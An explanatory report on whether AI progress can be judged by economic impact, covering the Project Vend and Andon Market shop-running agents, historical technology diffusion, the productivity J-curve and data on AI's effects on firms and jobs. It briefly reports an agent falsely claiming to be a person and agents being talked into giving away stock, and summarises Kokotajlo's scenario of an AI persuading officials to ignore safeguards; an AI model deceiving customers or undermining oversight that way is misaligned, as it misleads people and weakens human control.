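In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested the idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a messaging service. Claudius was instructed to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to Willison in *Project Vend*.

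Claudius lost money in this first phase. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where employees could get it free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts but brought them back within days. It also claimed for a time to be a person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of its faults.

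Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse supplier websites and collect money before ordering. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

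A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also had the same weaknesses as Claudius, since both ran on the same model. When an engineer proposed setting a price in advance for onions in January, both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958.

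The second phase can't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic also changed the tools, instructions and locations. Customers' behavior changed too, as employees got tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal had not tired of this, and they talked their machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

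### A shop with Suleyman's budget

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, the same amount as in Suleyman's test. Luna runs on Claude and manages two human employees. The founders had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

Luna interviewed and hired staff, found painters on Yelp and instructed them by phone. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then put them on sale, and it once left the shop without staff for three days. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports a loss of $13,000 in the first month. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.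 In September, a report on a visit to the shop had a headline stating that it had no customers and was losing money fast.

People made some of the decisions behind these losses. The lease commits the business to $270,000 in rent, nearly three times Luna's budget, and a good human manager might also have failed to make the location profitable. Observer reports that the founders were more interested in finding out what Luna could handle than in retail margins. But the publicity also brought in visitors whom an ordinary new shop would not get. In *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website, Luna explains that people who come for the novelty will return only if the quality is good.

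Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

### What running a business tests

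Someone who grades finished work can mark only what the test asked for. Nobody had asked Claudius to look for profitable requests, so the Irn-Bru offer tested whether it would notice one. Live trials also show whether an agent keeps to its own decisions, whereas a grader might give full marks to a policy that the agent later fails to apply. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written.

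*When an AI agent opens a new store* reports that Axel Backlund, a founder of Andon Labs, said Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually but might lack "something more strategic". This is consistent with the idea that an occupation involves more than its listed tasks, but final profit alone can't identify the missing ability. *AutoVend* (2026) makes a similar point about business simulations, and several newer simulations also measure progress along the way or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

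Simulations can be repeated, but their customers follow a formula, which would not have produced a surprise like an onion contract. Real shops produce such surprises, but they rely on human help that affects their accounts. In the first phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler, so Claudius's costs depended partly on what its testers charged. In the second phase, Claudius still had to ask a person before making any purchase. At Andon Market, the employees legally work for Andon Labs, whose human staff handle personnel matters, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

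The samples are also tiny. Five simulated runs give only a rough average, because one run can earn thousands of dollars while another sells nothing, and Andon Market is a single shop. To separate the manager's effect from the location's, Andon Labs would have to open several similar shops, randomly assign AI managers to some and human managers to the rest, and charge both groups for every hour of help.

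## Why economic impact trails capability

Even if Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, had been excellent at its job, the US economy would have looked the same, because one shop is too small to make a noticeable difference and other shopkeepers would have needed years to copy it. Economic historians have measured similar delays for earlier technologies, some lasting decades.

### Electric motors and computers

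The best-known case comes from the economic historian Paul David. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared computers with the electric motors that had replaced steam power in factories. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) added figures to the comparison. Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations for electric lighting in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors made up less than 0.5% of the mechanical power capacity of US manufacturing. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and passed 50% only in the 1920s. Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing surged between 1919 and 1929, roughly 40 years after Edison's first stations.

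Factory owners had bought motors long before that, but at first they used them much like steam engines. One large motor turned a shaft, and belts carried the power to a group of machines. This added expensive equipment without changing how the factory worked. Later, engineers gave each machine its own small motor, which let them redesign the whole factory, including how materials moved through it. David found that the productivity surge accompanied this later arrangement rather than electricity as such.

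David was responding to a remark the economist Robert Solow made in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US total factor productivity had grown by about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966, but by only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989. David answered that it was still early. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. By his comparison, computers had spread about as far through the US economy by the late 1980s as electrification had through its factories at the start of the twentieth century. Growth in output per hour picked up after 1997.

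This explains why computers had not helped much by 1987, but not why productivity growth had collapsed, since the slowdown began years before anyone had a personal computer. David also discusses a simpler explanation of Solow's puzzle from the economist Daniel Sichel, that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter much. Sichel estimated that hardware and software together added about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1993.

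Motors and computers could be unusually slow cases, so it helps to look at a larger sample. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lags varied a lot and were shorter for newer technologies. The average overstates the wait in the country that invented a technology, because it includes poor countries that got the technology long after rich ones. But it measures when a technology arrives in a country, and spreading to most of that country's firms takes longer. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of adoption converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

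Like electricity and computing, AI has many uses, and firms often have to change how they work to benefit from it. But a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and wiring, while a wholesaler today can use a new AI system through the computers and internet connection it already has. AI can also write some of the software needed to install it. These differences suggest a shorter delay. David warned against predicting one technology's path from another's, because the pace depends on decisions that people have not yet made. History therefore gives good reason to expect some delay, but it is not a reliable way to estimate how long the delay will be.

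### What causes the delay

Reorganising work was the main obstacle in David's factories, and offices later had a similar problem. He says companies added personal computers to their existing mainframes and often used them as little more than terminals. Employees produced better-looking reports, but companies hardly changed how they organised work. In the wholesaler's accounts office, software might eliminate the ten minutes it takes to enter an invoice, but if the invoice then waits three days for a manager's approval, the supplier still has to wait those three days to be paid.

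Firms also have to pay for things other than the AI itself. *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, lists useful products, staff training, organisational change, and suitable laws and norms as bottlenecks. These investments take time, and rapid progress in AI can give firms a reason to delay them. Suppose the wholesaler could spend $60,000 to connect its records to an AI system that saves $20,000 a year. If the same job will cost only $30,000 next year, waiting loses $20,000 in savings but cuts the cost of the job by $30,000.

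Trust depends on how a system fails as well as how often. Suppose a wholesaler can choose between two systems that each handle 95% of invoices correctly. One fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, so the wholesaler can send those to a bookkeeper and let the system do the rest. The other fails at random, so somebody has to check every invoice. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged. Liability makes firms even more cautious, since a customer who gets the wrong bill will complain to the wholesaler, not the developer.

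Unreliability is also a fault in the system, so delays it causes partly reflect missing capability. It isn't clear how developers will fix this fault. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks, which limits its speed. Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen if AI got better at applying what it learned in areas where data is easy to collect to other areas. If it did, firms would have much less to teach each new system, and past delays would be a worse guide to future ones.

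Regulation can keep a capable system out of use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of medical research, where society should not and will not let AI run large experiments on people by itself, however good it is. But even where AI is widely adopted, an effect on jobs may not appear. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a view he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reports that it has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016. This is only one hospital, and it might have hired even more radiologists without AI, but it shows that the number of radiologists would be a bad measure of what the models can do.

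A new capability may also cost too much for most uses at first. An AI system that costs $1 million a day to run could be worth the money to a government, but not to a wholesaler that needs its books kept. The price of electricity fell slowly at first and then faster. David reports that its real price in the United States fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, for a total fall of about 80%, most of it after 1902.

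Finally, output statistics can miss benefits that already exist. David says that statisticians tend to add a new product to their price indexes only after it has won a substantial share of the market, so they miss the period when its price falls fastest. As a result, they overestimate inflation and underestimate growth in real output. They also miss many improvements in service, such as being able to phone an airline's reservation desk at any hour. But measurement errors explain only part of Solow's puzzle. Services and other industries whose output is hard to measure had become a larger part of the economy, but even on assumptions that David calls extreme, this shift accounted for 12% of the slowdown in labour productivity.

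### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment also distorts productivity figures. Statisticians count a company's new delivery van as an investment, but if its employees spend a month correcting old records and working out new procedures, statisticians record the wages and mostly miss the value of the corrected records and new procedures.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that official figures will underestimate productivity growth in the early years of a technology like AI and overestimate it later. Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $10 million of goods a year. For three years, five of the employees stop making goods and redesign the company's work around AI, so sales fall to $9.5 million a year. Statisticians see the same workforce producing 5% less because they don't count the asset the company is building. In the fourth year,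 the five go back to making goods. The asset has cost $1.5 million in lost sales and now adds $300,000 a year, an ordinary return of 20%. Sales rise to $10.3 million, and statisticians see productivity jump by 8.4%.

Complete accounts would show no change in productivity in any of these years. The early fall came from investment, and the rise above $10 million was the return on it. On a graph, the official figures roughly form a J, dipping and then climbing above their starting point. In practice, a useful AI system would also raise true productivity, but the official figures would still show the gain late and then exaggerate it.

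Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their method to US data on computer hardware and software. At the end of 2017, their corrected level of TFP was 15.9% higher than the official one. In an earlier version of the paper (2018), they put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so official statistics understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. If the US had reached the later part of the curve, the gap would have been shrinking. These figures depend on estimates of assets that nobody records directly, so they are much less certain than the decimals suggest. In the 2018 version, which predates ChatGPT, they found that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing.

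Erik Brynjolfsson is also one of the three economists whose research agenda defines transformative AI by a sustained rise in TFP growth. According to his own model, official TFP figures would be slow to show that growth had reached the threshold, and might later show growth above the threshold when true growth was below it. Requiring a *sustained* rise makes the later error less likely but lengthens the initial delay.

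### One improvement, twenty years of growth

Gradual adoption alone can spread the economic effect of a single improvement in capability over decades. Suppose a new AI system raises output by 30% in every firm that uses it, and the system does not improve after its release. If firms with 5% of the economy's output adopt it each year, total output rises each year by 1.5% of its original level (0.05 × 0.30). These gains continue for 20 years, until every firm has adopted the system.

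Someone who judged capability by economic growth would see steady progress for 20 years, then stagnation. After five years, output would be up 7.5%, a quarter of the eventual gain, and they might conclude that the system could do only a quarter of what it really can.

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the last firms adopt them. The table compares steady adoption with an S-shaped curve in which half the economy has adopted the system after ten years.

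| Years since release | Output gain, steady adoption | Share adopted, S-shaped | Output gain, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5% | 12% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 15% | 50% | 15% |
| 15 | 22.5% | 88% | 26.4% |
| 20 | 30% | 98% | 29.5% |

With S-shaped adoption, the system adds about 0.7 points a year in the first five years and 2.3 points a year in the next five. A newspaper might reasonably report an AI breakthrough in year six, even though the system had not changed. Similarly, American manufacturing surged in the decade when electric motors passed the halfway mark, long after engineers had worked out how to build them.

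The lag may be much shorter for later improvements. Suppose that in year ten the developer releases a system that raises output by 60% instead of 30%, and the half of the economy using the old system switches immediately. Output then rises by another 15% of its original level in a single year, as much as in the previous ten years combined. An employer that has already reorganised its accounts office may only need to change a setting, whereas factories had to install better motors one at a time. Slow growth in the first years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that its later effects will also be slow.

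### Impact without general capability

Large economic effects can also make people overestimate a technology's abilities. Electric motors transformed manufacturing, even though all they do is turn, and in the 1920s they affected output far more than any chess program has. Cotra's definition excludes them because it requires *software* to cause the growth, not because their effects were too small. Software can be overestimated in the same way, since a program that only designed better batteries might add a great deal to world output and still be unable to write an email.

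Profit is even less closely connected to general ability, because it can rise when the market grows. Suppose a company makes a $5 profit each year from each customer of a translation app. If cheaper phones increase the number of customers from 200 million to 400 million, its annual profit doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion, though the app translates no better.

### What a definition should track

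An AI system's economic impact may not match its capability, so anyone who defines AGI has to choose which to track. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, defines AGI by capability. One of its six principles for a good definition is to focus on potential, not deployment. A system that could substitute for workers should count even if nobody uses it, as in Nilsson's employment test. Otherwise, a law that banned AI bookkeeping would make the software less of an AGI without changing what it can do.

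Morris and colleagues grade systems by how they compare with skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" AGI reaches the 99th. They think OpenAI's definition best matches the Exceptional level, but object that economic value seems to require deployment and may not capture all of intelligence. They place Suleyman's artificial capable intelligence at the Competent level. That level seems too low for his money-making test, because most competent sellers would fail it.

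Google DeepMind's later framework, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), moves further from economics. It proposes testing ten mental faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition, and reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms on each. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. This would reveal weaknesses that a job-based score might hide, but a system that outperforms most adults at reasoning may still be a poor bookkeeper. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot replace trials on the work a system will do, and they say GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can help predict economic impact.

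Developers and regulators who must decide on safeguards before a system's release have no data on its use. A capability definition is the most useful kind for them, although they have to trust the tests.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a different reason for not waiting for economic data. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that this could easily come before world GDP growth speeds up. To accelerate the whole economy, firms would have to design products, build factories and replace many workers with AI that costs less than they do, whereas one group might need only a single very expensive system to win a political struggle. Governments might also keep their best AI secret, or an AI system might only have to persuade people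 in power to ignore those who call for more safeguards.

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. Replying to a reader, he agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better indicator than world GDP, because growth would speed up there first, but he thought most of his argument still held. He calls the historical analogy far from perfect and says that the point of no return might also come years after growth accelerates, so his argument does not establish which will come first. It does give people who worry about catastrophe good reason to watch for specific dangerous abilities instead of growth. The conquests were also obvious to the people conquered, so there may be other signals even when GDP shows none.

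Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any definition of AGI marks an important moment. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was obvious and had immediate effects. AI's effects depend on decades of diffusion through firms and institutions, so they think a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives employers and governments no reason to act. By their account, annual growth averaged less than 3% even during the Industrial Revolution, which therefore would not have met Nadella's benchmark of 10%. The Industrial Revolution was remarkable because its growth lasted for decades.

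They also argue that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world and not an AI system, so it would be absurd to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs. This goes too far. In their example, a medical researcher cannot do the job because society would not allow the experiments, but a surgeon who loses her licence still has her skill. Their better argument is that nobody can build a convincing imitation of messy real work, so we may not know what a system can do until many firms have tried it. Their advice to follow diffusion is sound for an employer or a finance minister, who mainly needs to know when AI will change costs or tax revenue.

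The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual early effects would not prove that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The upgrade example supports this objection because it includes both ten slow years and a sudden jump.

Kokotajlo disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether AI has to spread widely before it can do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which depends on what people allow a system to do, and they expect businesses and regulators to insist on oversight. Kokotajlo's scenarios need only one government, company or AI system to get around that oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception for self-improving AI, which they concede could have sudden effects even if wider diffusion stayed slow, and they recommend early-warning systems for it.

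## What AI in use has done to firms, jobs and output

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to follow diffusion is easier to take now that statistical agencies, payroll companies and AI developers publish data on AI in use. Unlike controlled tests, these data describe firms serving real customers. But nearly all the data are observational: people and firms chose whether to use AI, so users and non-users may have differed before the users adopted it.

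### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to May 2026. The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. It was about 40% in the information sector but only 14% in retail.

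These figures can't be compared directly with older ones. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", but it now asks about AI in any business function. According to TechInformed, the new wording almost doubled the reported share, so a chart that joins the two series shows a surge caused by the change in the question. For example, a wholesaler that used AI only for marketing could have answered no in October and yes in December without changing how it used AI.

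Firms have recently predicted their own AI adoption well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

Larger firms use AI more, so the share of firms using it understates the share of workers who could come into contact with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the Census survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms had 32% of the employees. The 32% includes everyone at a firm where only the sales team uses AI, so it isn't the share of employees who used AI themselves. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business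 functions covered by the supplement.

Surveys of workers give higher figures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites studies that put adoption among US workers close to 50%. Even if everyone at the firms that report using AI used it, they would make up only 32% of employees. The surveys differ in date and wording, but many people probably use AI at work without their employer reporting it.

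### What people use it for

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies samples of conversations with Claude by the work task they resemble. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic found more than 3,000 different tasks, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations. The index also separates automation, in which the user hands over a task with little further input, from augmentation, in which the user learns something, gets feedback or works on the task with Claude. Augmentation made up just over half of conversations on the Claude website, while automation dominated the requests that other companies' software sends to Claude.

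The employment test is about automation, but the share of automated conversations is a poor measure of what Claude can do alone, because how much people delegate depends partly on the product. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that people who wrote a blog post or article in its chat products typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times. In Claude Code, its tool for programmers, the typical session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models more often, but people also delegated more in Claude Code when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.

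People also stay more involved in work that pays better. Conversations about the tasks of highly paid occupations had about 1.5 times as many turns as those about low-paid ones, and Claude wrote about a third more in each turn. This might be because Claude needs more help with difficult work or because people check important work more carefully, but the logs don't show which. The logs also include many things that no employer would pay for. About 35% of chat conversations on weekdays are personal, and nearly half are at weekends.

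Anthropic linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. The respondents said AI could do more of their work than the records for their occupations showed Claude doing, but less than theoretical ratings implied. This is consistent with use lagging behind ability and the theoretical ratings being an upper limit. But the respondents were frequent Claude users, only 12% were women, and about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers. Most (86%) also said AI made them faster, but the developers METR studied in 2025 believed the same while AI was slowing them down.

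### Twice as much code, but not twice as much software

Software is the best place to look for effects on firms, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they produce. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that gave its developers unlimited AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

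The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

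The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. A simple average over all the months after adoption gives an increase of 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI give about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

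The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But colleagues couldn't keep up with the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, but this is a crude measure of quality that would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain next year.

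More code is also worth little until somebody can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would include few undetected AI users. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

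| What they counted | Output after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI therefore makes a programmer 17 times or 1.3 times as productive, depending on what one counts. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common in the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the three months after release had not risen in any of them.

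Demirer and colleagues explain the decline from code to releases with the same kind of bottleneck that limits growth in economic models. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is only 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with two equally important inputs, code and human review,

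output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and review both start at 1. If code rises to 2.8 and review stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code, it rises by only 26%. Once code has reached 2.8, better review would therefore help a great deal, while writing code faster would add almost nothing.

Anthropic uses AI more than most companies, and its employees have run into the same problem. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Output per person had risen, but even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a human. If the six hours include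 waiting, agents were working for only about 1.2 of them.

Junior positions fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. Smaller changes seem to be common among its customers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that many of the most valuable uses came from reorganising work. Anthropic sells Claude, and its customers are not a random sample of employers, but lower hiring also appears in data from companies it doesn't serve.

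### What exposure scores predict

Many studies of employment first group occupations by their exposure to AI. An exposure score does not predict job losses, as BLS warns about its own categories, and it does not measure what AI can do.

For each of its five sources, BLS ranks the occupations from least to most exposed, then groups them into categories by rank. If a new model could do twice as many tasks in every occupation, the ranks would stay the same and no occupation would move to a higher category. The categories therefore show which occupations AI fits better at a given time, but they can't measure progress in what AI can do.

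BLS's projections are consistent with its warning about job losses. Michael Horrigan and Erik Vasilauskas sorted occupations into four groups by their own measure of exposure to AI. BLS projects that employment will grow in all four groups between 2024 and 2034, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026). In the most exposed group, BLS expects jobs that require a degree to grow by 7.2% and jobs that require only a high-school diploma to shrink by 3.6%.

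The record so far is just as mixed. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared occupations in which people used Microsoft's Copilot successfully for much of the work with occupations in which it was hardly any use. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by about 4% in the 38 occupations in the first group and fell by about 1% in the 35 in the second. The period includes the pandemic and ends before AI agents were common, so the comparison is only weak evidence about AI's effects now.

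Job counts can be a misleading measure of what machines can do. Employment of roofers' helpers, one of the jobs on Nilsson's list, fell by 42%, although their AI applicability score was 0.01. Employment of technical writers rose by 9%, although their score was 0.38, near the top. Scoring the employment test from payroll records would therefore credit machines with the work of roofers' helpers but not with technical writing.

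Broady and colleagues also checked a 2017 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations they could match, compared with 6% in moderate-risk ones. But this average gives every occupation the same weight, and one of the 36 high-risk occupations is modelling, in which employment rose by 131%. Without that occupation, the high-risk average would also be a fall of about 6%.

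### Young workers

The clearest sign that AI has affected jobs is among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, compared with 6% for all workers.

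Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer, not by dismissing more. Suppose an accounting firm has 40 employees under 26, and each year ten leave or turn 26 and it hires ten others under 26. If it starts hiring only eight a year, it will have 32 after four years, a fall of 20%, without anyone losing a job. Unemployment caused by AI could be hard to notice here, because the people affected never worked at the firm.

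Several things besides AI might explain the gap. Higher interest rates hurt some industries more than others, but the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid, a pattern that interest rates wouldn't obviously produce.

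Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education that occupations require. Young graduates may be having trouble for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that people learn at university, in which case removing the effect of education would also remove part of AI's effect.

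Timing also complicates attributing the decline to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year, so AI can hardly explain a decline that began much earlier. Some differences between exposed and unexposed occupations in the ADP data also date back to the pandemic, although exposed young workers had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022.

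The gap may not be the same size in the country as a whole. ADP's sample has too many large firms and too few restaurants and shops, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their findings, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also acknowledge that estimates that account for overall changes in each firm's hiring now depend more on how they are calculated. They call the results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

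In Denmark, by contrast, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI chatbots on workers' earnings or recorded hours. They surveyed about 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their time on average. The study compares people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss an effect on graduates who were not hired. It also ended before most of the growth in the American gap.

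Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, we could not conclude that it can do 19% of young people's jobs. An employer might stop hiring juniors because one experienced accountant with AI can now do some of their tasks, or because it expects AI to be able to do the jobs in two years and doesn't want to train people in the meantime. In the second case, jobs would disappear before AI could do them, and economic impact would be a leading indicator of capability.

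### What could show up in national output

US productivity statistics do not separate AI from other causes of growth, but a rough calculation shows how much AI could add through software. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 4% of US workers. If these workers earn about twice the average, they receive roughly 8% of all wages, which is about 4.8% of GDP if labour receives 60% of income. If AI raised the useful output of all these workers by 30%, the increase that Demirer and colleagues found for software releases, GDP would rise by about 1.4% (0.048 × 0.30), or less than 0.4% a year if spread over four years.

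A gain of that size could easily go unnoticed among ordinary changes in productivity growth. Using the 180% increase in commits instead would give a gain of more than 2% a year, which would be hard to miss. Both figures are too high for the present, because not everyone in these occupations writes software and not all of them use AI. If most of the additional software has no users, the real contribution may be close to zero.

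GDP can also rise because of AI before AI does any useful work. When a company builds a data centre, statisticians count the building and the domestically made equipment as investment, even if the computers sit idle. Rapid growth could therefore reflect what investors expect AI to do. The J-curve leads to the opposite error, because official figures miss much of the time firms spend reorganising. To attribute growth to AI, economists would need to show that productivity rose more in firms that used it, and that those firms were not already improving faster.

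### AI revenue and the wage bill

Some people try to avoid these problems by comparing what customers pay AI developers with what employers pay workers. US employers pay more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so $120 billion a year in AI revenue from American customers would equal about 1% of that.

That revenue equals 1% of the country's wage bill, but it doesn't measure the share of work done by AI, because it depends on the price of AI. If AI did the work at a tenth of the cost of a person, the $120 billion would buy work that would have cost $1.2 trillion, or 10% of the wage bill, if people had done it. If the price of AI then halved and customers used 50% more of it, revenue would fall by a quarter while the amount of work rose by half. But much of the AI use that people pay for replaces no paid work, such as an experiment that a firm abandons or an evening of writing fan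 fiction with a chatbot.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Measuring AI's contribution by spending would have greatly overestimated its growth.

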